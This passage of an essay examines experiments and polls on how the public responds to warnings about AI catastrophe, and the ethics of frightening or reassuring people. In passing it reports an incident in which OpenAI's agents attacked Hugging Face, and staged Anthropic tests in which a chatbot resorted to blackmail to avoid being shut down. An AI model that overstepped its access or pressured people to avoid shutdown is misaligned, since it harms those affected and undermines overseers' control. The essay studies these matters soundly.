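In that round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious thinks the incident made later dangers seem plausible instead of invented.

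This suggests that people who distrust the executives may still be persuaded by an event that others have investigated. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction. Engagious does not report the number of participants, any measured effect or the name of a client. It also wrote the optimistic script that participants found weak, and a company promoting AI would presumably have written a better one.

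A much larger experiment about jobs produced a similar change in policy preferences. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Some read an invented politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Reading it raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group. An optimistic statement lowered the share by 2.6 points.

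### Willingness to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages would lead people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Participants answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk did worst, though the youngest adults ranked it fourth out of six.

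Trippenbach and colleagues offer several possible explanations: people avoid thoughts of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about something unlike anything in their own lives. The first relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs. When 21 laboratories jointly repeated a well-known experiment on the theory, they found little or no effect. The third explanation fits the results better. Weapons of mass destruction also involve mass death, but they did better than existential risk, perhaps because people have seen pictures of Hiroshima.

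The ranking can't show whether any of the messages would make people act. Participants had to choose the most and least compelling of the four messages, whether all of them were moving or none were, and there was no control group that saw no message. The jobs theme may also be less useful than its score suggests. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

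Battiston and colleagues came closer to measuring action. They offered participants a choice of three petitions on AI and automation (optimistic, pessimistic or balanced) and gave them a link to the chosen petition on Change.org at the end of the survey. Almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% of the sample did. Some of this gap comes from the inconvenience of finishing the survey and then going to another website, but anyone who wants to influence a government has to overcome inconvenience too.

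The pessimistic statement made people want more intervention but had no significant effect on their intention to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced that intention by about three points. The researchers could not link actual signatures to the statements people had read, so the pessimistic statement may have affected signing without affecting the intention to sign. Unemployment is much less frightening than extinction, and people can do something about it for themselves, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about catastrophe.

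### Why the results conflict

Extinction messages look effective in Roniger's experiment but ineffective in the one by Trippenbach and colleagues. Both results can be right, because Roniger compared messages with no message, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared them with one another. Suppose that 3% of people would contact their representative about AI without any message, 4% would after reading about extinction and 6% would after reading about jobs. The extinction message would look effective in an experiment with a control group, but would rank below the jobs message in one that only compared the two.

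The studies also measure different outcomes. Someone can raise her estimate of the risk and still oppose a pause because she thinks it would help China. Someone else can want AI companies to report incidents because of fraud and hacking, without believing that AI could kill everyone. A person who is worried and wants new laws may still do nothing because she doubts that anyone would listen. National polls mostly record opinions, so they reveal little about what people do.

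A frightening message can raise people's stated willingness to act much more than it changes what they do. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, about 7% of the people who said they would sign a petition did so. If a message raised stated willingness by five percentage points, and the additional people followed through at the same rate, the share who signed would rise by only about 0.35 points. In a country with 200 million adults, that would still be 700,000 signatures, but only if every adult read the message and was offered the petition.

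The audiences also differed. Half of the Harvard audience started at 50% or higher, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's participants came from an online panel balanced for gender and ideology. A message that strengthens the views of people who already worry could fail to persuade others, or annoy them.

### Researchers with a cause

Some of the people who study these messages also want them to work. Nate Soares, who wrote up the Harvard survey with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, was also the speaker that evening. He co-wrote the book and is president of MIRI, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They say they want to mobilise the public so that governments will reduce AI risks. They take extinction seriously, but recommend talking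 about jobs and children as a more effective way to build support for safeguards. Roniger received money from Lightspeed Grants, which supports work on humanity's long-term future.

This doesn't make their findings false. Kestin and Soares list most of the weaknesses of their own survey, and Roniger criticizes her dissertation more harshly than most critics would. But advocates choose which questions to study, and nobody in this group has studied whether a frightening message makes people's beliefs about the risk less accurate. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Battiston and colleagues are academic researchers with no declared position on AI catastrophe. Their experiments also produced less dramatic results, though they used shorter messages or different subjects.

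Frightening people for a good cause may work without being acceptable. For example, stories about children may work best even if children are not the people most at risk.

### How long the effects last

Most of these studies measured opinions within minutes or an hour of the message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again a couple of months later and found no remaining difference in policy preferences between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, which might have changed people's priorities.

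The follow-up was also too small to rule out a modest lasting effect. If each of the four groups had about 750 people, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would have been about five percentage points. The follow-up would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect if it had fully persisted, but could easily have missed an effect half that size.

Reading a few paragraphs once also differs from what the public experiences, since people may hear about AI extinction dozens of times, from friends as well as newspapers. Repetition could make the danger seem more believable or more boring. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects might build up over repeated exposure, but no experiment on AI catastrophe has followed people for long enough to test this.

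### What nobody has tested

The most obvious missing experiment would test Witte's model directly. Researchers could give people a strong or a mild account of the risk, and then either explain a response that has a realistic chance of working or say nothing about responses. If the model is right, the strong account without a response should produce the most denial. If Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding carries over to AI, that account should still do better than the mild one. Researchers could then give participants their representative's phone number, as Leventhal gave students a map, and count the calls.

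*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compares eight ways a chatbot can try to get people to act on political issues. One stirs up empathy and moral outrage, while another helps people plan when, where and how they will act. Using both in conversations about AI catastrophe would show whether fear makes people more likely to act when they already have a good plan.

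No published experiment appears to have compared responses to the same warning from an AI company, a government and an independent scientist. Engagious came closest, but it replaced the executives with an incident rather than another speaker. No one has measured how people respond to a second warning after the first seemed to be a false alarm, which will matter if developers predict disasters within six to twelve months and they don't happen.

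The harm that frightening messages might do has received even less attention. None of the experiments described here reports whether extinction messages made people sleep badly, give up saving for a pension or decide against having children. Someone who becomes convinced that everyone will die within ten years could do any of these things without denying the risk or signing a petition. Researchers who surveyed people only about perceived risk and support for regulation would miss this harm and conclude that the message had worked.

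## What the public believes about AI catastrophe, and how far it understands it

Experiments show how people respond to a single article or talk, but most people form their views of AI from months of news and conversation. Opinion polls are the main evidence of those views. A poll can measure worry (how much a danger troubles someone), belief (how likely they think it is) or understanding (whether they know what the danger is and why experts disagree about it). These three don't always go together. A nervous flyer may dread a crash, correctly believe that one is very unlikely, and not know how planes stay in the air.

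### Worry about extinction and belief in it

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in all. From 9 to 13 October, Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and the *Washington Post* about various risks from the growth of AI. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026).

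Both figures can be right, because a 2% chance of everyone dying is a low probability but still a good reason for concern. Suppose that 30 people in a group of 100 put the chance of extinction at 20% or more, 45 put it at about 2%, and 25 think it is practically zero. If the first two groups are concerned but only the first calls the risk high, pollsters will find that 75% are concerned and 30% think the risk is high.

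The wording widens the gap. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" describes a very weak possibility, so it is easy to be at least somewhat concerned about it. Ipsos asked about extinction alongside hacking, which 73% called a high risk, and job losses, which 65% called a high risk. Extinction may have seemed far-fetched by comparison. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes from the Quinnipiac result that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. That is reasonable if "a risk" means any chance above zero, but the result doesn't show how large they think the chance is.

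The table shows three more American polls with different questions about extinction. They come from The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) and YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | What people said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | US adults | 73% concerned about a threat to human survival |
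| Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | 33% saw a high risk of extinction |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% thought extinction from AI likely |
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | 16% named AI among the likeliest causes of extinction |

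A campaigner could accurately quote the first row, and an AI company the last. YouGov's figure is so low partly because people could choose at most three causes. Nuclear war came first with 55%, and anyone who chose it along with climate change and a pandemic could not also choose AI.

YouGov used different wording again on 10 September 2026, when it asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). Someone who put the chance at 1% could fairly give either answer.

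Polling methods also affect the results. Public First's 63% includes 17% who thought AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity, which is hard to reconcile with how few people treat AI as an urgent issue. Roser leaves out polls of online panels that anyone can join, because their results can be badly biased. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. Careless respondents can greatly inflate the share who appear to give a rare, extreme answer. YouGov also uses a panel of volunteers, so its trends are probably more reliable than its exact percentages.

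### Whether the events of 2026 changed opinion

By October 2026 Americans had heard about the attack on Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger's estimate and Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Measuring whether any of this changed their minds requires answers to the same question from before and after. Such data are scarce, as Our World in Data points out, because most surveys of AI cover only a single point in time.

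The few available comparisons show little sudden change in opinion. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about as large, the margin of error on the change is about four points, so the rise could be chance.

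On some questions, opinion had already worsened before the summer. Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, which only returned it to about its 2023 level. Gallup interviewed people in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same as in 2023. The big increase came earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared. But Pew asked about the increased use of AI "in daily life", so a person who started to fear extinction might not have changed her answer.

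YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults it surveyed were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* reports that the share fell to 36% in late 2024, although AI models had become much more capable by then. YouGov (2025) put it at 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

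Liberals and conservatives answered the same question very differently in September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, compared with 44% of conservatives, down from 45%. Liberals may have found the warnings more convincing, or they may have been reacting against a president who called the danger a hoax. The two figures for liberals are three years apart, so some of the change may have happened long before the summer.

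Even a clear jump in September would not show whether people were responding to the warnings or to the incidents. Many people probably first heard of the Hugging Face attack through Amodei's warning. Everyone was exposed to both at about the same time, and no comparable group of Americans heard about only one. The change from August to September in the Reuters/Ipsos poll comes closest to isolating the effect of the warnings, because the attack was already public in August. But judging by the Engagious focus groups, few people had heard of it by then, and Anthropic disclosed another incident in early September.

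Asking people what changed their minds doesn't solve the problem, because people are often wrong about why they do things. Almost one in four Britons told the pollster Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them said they had only cut down, and someone who rarely used a chatbot anyway may like to give a principled reason. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found in October that half of Britons still used AI every week.

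### Whom people trust and what they want

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust in them at all, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. In a May poll reported by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, though 71% also said they were trying to advance science and medicine. Three in five Britons do not like the big AI companies, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026).

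People can distrust AI companies and still believe their employees' warnings. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* reports a Public First poll that asked 2,094 French adults about AI lab employees who warn of extinction. Of those polled, 49% thought the employees sincerely believed in the danger, and 25% thought the warnings were marketing. The share who called them marketing rose to 34% among respondents aged 25 to 34. People may reasonably find a warning from inside a company more credible than a reassurance from its chief executive.

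People don't trust governments much more than companies on AI. Registered voters in an NBC News poll of 1,000 did not trust either party to handle it adequately, The Washington Times (2026) reports. In October, 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was dealing with AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry's narrow lead seems odd given Quinnipiac's results. Perhaps some people think the industry is the only one of the four that understands the technology, and others may have changed their minds during 2026.

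People agree much more on safety rules. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In early 2026, 65% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). In a King's College London survey reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, two-thirds of Britons wanted close regulation even if it slowed development.

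Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but support for stopping it depends on the choices offered. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% hold this view. When Public First offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

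Fewer people support caution when it means giving up something they value. Public First asked people in France whether they would let their country fall behind in return for safer and more responsible AI. About 43% said they would and 40% said they would not. Around 53% of Britons and Canadians accepted the same trade-off. A politician who promised safety rules because of the 86% figure could therefore lose many of those supporters if a rival argued that the rules would make the country fall behind.

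Many people who think AI is likely to cause extinction don't treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the sample expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected it. Some may have been thinking of the distant future, and others may think politicians can't do anything about it. Some probably chose "likely" because it was an easy answer.

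### What people know about AI

Few surveys have tested what people know about AI instead of asking how much they think they know. Battiston and colleagues did so in their three-country survey, and paid people for correct answers. They asked whether language models such as ChatGPT use prediction techniques, follow a predefined set of rules, or have a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Only 24% chose prediction, the correct answer, although random guessing would have produced about 33%. This suggests that many people have a mistaken idea of how the models work and were not simply guessing.

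The same researchers asked how many industrial robots there were per 1,000 workers in each country. About 12% came within five of the right number, and most people guessed too high.

Americans rate their own understanding much higher than the factual test suggests. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 62% said they understood a great deal or a fair amount about what AI is, and 55% said the same about the issues surrounding it. Different people took the factual test, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but pollsters probably shouldn't assume that people who answer confidently are well informed.

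People who know more about AI, or say they do, don't necessarily worry less about it. In late 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. But the Chapman University fear survey found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. Using AI may reduce worry, or people who are less worried may be more willing to use it.

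The factual test is also a limited measure of how well people understand catastrophic risk. Someone can know that a language model predicts text but be wrong about whether it could help a person make a pathogen, while someone who thinks it works like a brain may still know that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, but the pollsters did not check what they had learned.

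### What kind of catastrophe people expect

People seem to fear humans misusing AI more than AI acting alone. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News found the same order, though most Americans worried about both. Many people who worry about human survival may therefore be thinking of terrorists or hostile governments rather than the loss of control that Hubinger and Amodei describe.

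The two fears call for different safeguards, so a poll that combines them is a poor guide to policy. No national poll appears to have asked people to describe in their own words how AI could kill everyone, so nobody knows how many have a particular sequence of events in mind.

Some survey answers look like a reaction to the word "AI". In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, published in 2026, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than the 43% who had said this about AI in June 2025. Concern about technology in general ought to be higher than concern about AI alone, because technology includes nuclear weapons, and 55% had named nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction. Most people evidently don't work through a list of possible disasters before they answer.

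A poll's percentage can also stay steady while many people change their answers. The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues the totals hardly changed, but many individuals switched sides as if at random. If 20% of Americans stopped being concerned about AI between two polls and another 20% started, the published figure would not move. To detect this, researchers would have to ask the same people again over months or years, and nobody appears to have done so for AI extinction. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of The Argument, thinks that public opinion on AI is still forming and that "nothing is stable".

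### What consent requires

Informed consent to the risk of AI catastrophe requires understanding. People should know roughly what could happen, that qualified people disagree about how likely it is, and how far anyone can test for it. Polls measure this understanding less than they measure worry or beliefs about the probability of disaster, but consent requires neither worry nor a particular estimate. A patient can calmly give valid consent to a dangerous operation, and fear does not show that a patient has understood it. Experts' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from well under 1% to more than 50%, so a citizen who settles on 2% has not necessarily misunderstood anything.

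Pollsters could measure some of this understanding with factual questions. They could ask whether a developer's "very low" risk rating covers criminals who misuse the model (Anthropic's rating of Opus 4.6 did not), whether a model might behave better when it recognises a test, and whether an American company needs a federal licence to release a new model. They could then compare the answers with people's views on a pause. If those who answered correctly held much the same views as everyone else, the existing polls would be a fair guide to what an informed public would want. Otherwise, the 48% share in favour of a pause might rise or fall as people learned more.

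## When it is right to shape public emotion about risk

Even if consent depends on understanding and not on worry, it would be hard to inform the public about AI without stirring any emotion, since a dry statement that AI could kill everyone is still frightening. It would also be a mistake if people need emotions to judge a risk properly, and scholars disagree about whether they do.

### Emotion as bias and as insight

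Research on decisions has mostly treated emotion as a threat to rational choice, according to the publisher's description of the essay collection *Emotions and Risky Technologies*. In one of the essays, *Moral Heuristics and Risk*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) argues that much everyday morality consists of simple, intuitive rules that usually work well but go wrong when people apply them outside the situations they suit.

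For example, in an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, people chose between two air bags. With one, drivers had a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. With the other, the chance was 1%, plus a one-in-10,000 chance that the bag itself would kill them. Most people chose the first, which nearly doubled their risk. They apparently felt betrayed by a safety device that could kill, a reaction that is more useful for choosing friends than for choosing air bags.

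The philosopher Sabine Roeser defends the opposite view in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2020). She thinks an emotion can be both a feeling and a judgement. Someone who is indignant about a factory's pollution, for example, has judged that its owner is wronging the neighbours. Paul Slovic regards feelings about risk as a useful shortcut that slower analysis should correct. Roeser thinks his findings support a stronger conclusion, that feelings reveal values such as justice, fairness and autonomy, which calculations of risk leave out. On her view, a citizen who is angry that a few companies are gambling with her life has noticed an unfairness that an estimate of the probability doesn't include.

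Roeser accepts that emotions are fallible. She thinks moral knowledge also requires facts and logic, and that people should compare their reactions with those of others. She adds that agreement can be more dangerous than disagreement, because a group that shares a mistake may never notice it. Her critic Madeleine Hayenhjelm objects that people react emotionally to a situation as someone presents it, so the description determines what will seem morally important. Roeser replies that emotions also have a role in careful thought about distant and complicated situations. That is true, but Hayenhjelm's objection is serious for mass communication, where a company or campaigner often writes the description and the audience hears it alone.

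In the air bag experiment, people were right to feel that a manufacturer owes them a device that doesn't kill them, but the feeling misled them about which car was safer. Emotion seems to be a better guide to who should be held responsible for a danger than to how large the danger is. A speaker may therefore reasonably make people indignant or afraid, as long as the fear doesn't replace evidence about probability.

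### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is often defined as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out two problems with this definition. Few real tactics bypass reasoning completely. And if every appeal to feeling counts as manipulation, so does a graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs, which doesn't seem manipulative.

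Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition covers many advertising tricks but not nagging or guilt trips, which are easy to notice. In Robert Noggle's earlier account, a manipulator tries to trick someone into a false belief, a misplaced focus or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Other writers also count pressure, as when a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. Michael Klenk thinks carelessness is enough, so a campaigner manipulates people if she doesn't care whether her method gives them good reasons. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any single definition can cover all the cases.

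Most philosophers think that manipulation can sometimes be justified, for example to make a terrorist reveal where he hid a bomb. But medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, and a surgeon who manipulates a patient into a beneficial operation still lacks the patient's informed consent. Similarly, a campaign that frightened citizens into supporting an excellent law might save many lives, but their support would not show that they had consented.

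People can evaluate a message without settling on a definition. The trickery account suggests an evidence test, which a message passes if the emotion fits what the speaker knows. The hidden-influence account suggests a disclosure test, which a message passes if the speaker would willingly tell the audience how and why she chose it. The concern about reasoning suggests a reflection test, which a message passes if listeners would still accept it given the relevant facts and time to think.

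The evidence test is hard to apply when experts disagree so widely about the size of the risk, because no single level of fear fits all their estimates. A speaker can still aim for the level of concern that fits her own honest estimate, and say that other qualified people disagree.

### Frightening stories with named victims

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had served as his "suicide coach" (PolitiFact). Megan Garcia, who sued another chatbot company after the death of her 14-year-old son, told her story to a Senate hearing. Another mother testified there as "Jane Doe" (Fortune, 2025). These parents decided for themselves whether to speak and how much to reveal. Campaigners who retell such a story should have the family's agreement and make clear which parts are allegations.

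A single case can show what kind of harm is possible and how much it matters, but it is poor evidence of how often the harm occurs. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that Raine's death leads people to think such cases are more common than they may be, but still consider vivid stories useful for raising public concern, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who relies on that error fails the evidence test, but she could pass it by telling the same story and adding what researchers know about how often such harm happens, or saying that they don't know.

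Nate Soares has cited Raine's death as evidence of how hard AI is to control, according to Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert* (2025). This is a legitimate argument, since OpenAI presumably did not want its product to behave as the family alleges. But the conclusion that a much more capable AI would kill everyone requires several more steps, and grief for the boy is not evidence for any of them.

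Sometimes the victim is imaginary. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI risk, posted one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), it reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. The people at risk in the experiment were fictional. A viewer who clicked because she thought an AI had murdered someone would probably feel cheated when she learned this, so the title fails the reflection test even if the video explained the experiment accurately.

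虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary on who produces anxiety about AI, makes a similar complaint about a widely quoted 96% blackmail rate. Headlines left out that the researchers had deliberately closed off every acceptable alternative before the model resorted to blackmail. Even careful advocates can blur the difference between staged tests and real incidents. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* tells people to avoid hyperbole and point to "real incidents", but its examples include AIs "blackmailing humans". Since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, campaigners have had less need to rely on staged events.

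### Calming words that protect investment or order

There is nothing wrong with an official calming people to prevent disorder if the evidence supports calm. Franklin Roosevelt's radio talk in the 1933 banking crisis also passes the disclosure test. He could openly say that he wanted people to stop withdrawing their money, because nearly all of them wanted the banks to survive. A minister who calls AI safe mainly to keep investors from leaving could not admit that motive without undermining the reassurance. His listeners may value investment too, but they would want to weigh it against the danger themselves.

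Suppose a cyberattack carried out with AI cuts off a city's electricity, and engineers expect repairs to take three days. The mayor fears queues at petrol stations, so she announces that power will probably return by evening. She may prevent the queues, but a diabetic who needs to keep insulin cold will lose hours he could have used to find cold storage. The same announcement would be helpful if the engineers did expect to finish by evening.

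The same standard should apply to commercial optimism. According to 虎嗅网, Build American AI, a group that opposes strict regulation, offers creators $5,000 for an optimistic post and is backed by more than $140 million in political money. A paid post about AI's benefits to medicine may be entirely true, but it is misleading if the audience takes it for the creator's spontaneous opinion or if it implies that the benefits make the dangers small.

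### Hopeful messages that test well

A campaigner who has read Roniger's study might choose a hopeful message because it seems to win slightly more support for regulation than a frightening one. Testing messages is not wrong in itself, since it can also show which explanations people understand. But two accurate messages can lead people to different decisions. For example, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die.

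Some people defend such choices by saying that a surgeon has to give either the survival rate or the death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that a man on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse shoving a rival out of the door. The surgeon can avoid most of the problem by giving both figures. Similarly, someone who tells the public that tests can catch dangerous abilities before a model's release can add that no test can yet prove a model safe.

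Hope should also fit the evidence. The Center for AI Safety advises offering some hope, because listeners who hear only about danger will feel hopeless. It suggests mentioning that the US AI Safety Institute tests major models before release. The US government renamed the institute in 2025, dropping the word "safety". The institute still tests models, but the change shows that encouraging facts need checking as often as frightening ones. A speaker who sees little reason for hope should not invent any, but she can truthfully say that the outcome is uncertain and that people can still influence it.

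### Campaigning on jobs or children

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has long worked on extinction risk from AI. In early 2026 it began an $8 million advertising campaign in five states about protecting "what's human" in relationships, values and the workforce, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026). The institute's announcement quoted Megan Garcia and presented the proposed laws as a way to protect residents' safety, privacy, jobs and healthcare.

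Campaigners can reasonably defend this approach because the harms to workers and children are real, and some of the same laws would help with both these harms and catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues list compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this overlap with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the campaigner Alex McCoy says that people feel the economic harms now, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

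Critics consider it dishonest for campaigners to choose their arguments by polling. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also invests in AI companies, writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed that persuaders in a democracy should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share, which would support part of this criticism. His rule would forbid campaigners from using concern for children to win votes if they don't feel it, but would allow the appeal if they worry about children and worry even more about extinction, as most campaigners probably do.

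The charge of concealment becomes serious when the two aims call for different laws. Trippenbach and colleagues fear that a campaign about children could win age limits for chatbots and go no further. But a parent who joined to protect her daughter may have wanted just those limits, and a cap on the size of new models would do little to protect the child. If 100,000 people sign a petition for child-safe chatbots and the organiser then tells Congress that they support a halt to frontier development, the organiser has misrepresented them.

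The Future of Life Institute meets this standard fairly well. Its website lists the advertising campaign alongside a project about losing control of superintelligent agents, so anyone who looks can discover its wider concerns, but few people who see a short advertisement will look. Adding a sentence to the advertisement saying that the group also fears advanced AI could escape human control would remove most of the objection, even if it made the advertisement less popular.

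OpenAI did worse when it used the same subject. Lawyers working for the company founded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked child-safety groups to endorse its proposals. According to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, organisers said nobody had told them OpenAI was behind it, and at least two groups withdrew their support when they found out. Their withdrawal shows that the coalition's appeal clearly failed the reflection test.

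### Paid messengers

Both sides also pay people whom audiences already trust. According to 虎嗅网, the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder says that a lobbying group offered her money to warn that AI would destroy humanity. The group had already written the script, including the fear she was supposed to show. She refused and did not name the client. Audiences can't learn much about a risk from a speaker's fear or calm if someone has paid the speaker to show it.

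Payment alone doesn't make a message manipulative. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns on extinction risk, sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science programme that drew 1.8 million views. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, but wants viewers to hear different opinions. A presenter can honestly explain an argument he doubts if viewers know who paid for the episode and he doesn't pretend to be convinced.

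Donors can be harder to identify. Public First Action, which supports AI regulation and lists transparency among its main aims, passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to political committees that influence elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Build American AI also hides its donors. Voters who would discount a message if they knew who paid for it have the same complaint against both groups.

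### The harms of alarm and of silence

By April 2026 someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that an OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". This doesn't establish that the book caused the attack. Very few people who hear such warnings become violent, but the audience can be very large. If 100 million people hear that AI developers are about to kill everyone, a tenth of them believe it, and one believer in ten million turns violent, there will be one attacker. People who give such warnings should therefore also say that violence is wrong and would not remove the danger, since other developers would carry on.

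There is much less evidence on anxiety and fatalism. Hearing that everyone may soon die could plausibly cause both, but the experiments described earlier did not measure them. Exaggerated fear can also lead to bad policy. Ng argues that oil companies spread fear of nuclear power, which held back its development and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. He gives no source for the figure, and high costs also held nuclear power back, so it is unclear how many of those deaths were due to fear. Still, coal smoke has killed far more people than nuclear accidents, and a public that feared AI too much could similarly lose medical advances.

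Silence about a risk harms people by leaving them unable to prepare, object or vote. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (thezvi), Soares, who had previously struggled to get lawmakers' attention, describes a September 2026 meeting with one member of Congress that grew to include about six. They asked him "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?". They may have been more frightened than the evidence justified, but legislators need to hear about a danger before they can ask whether it is real.

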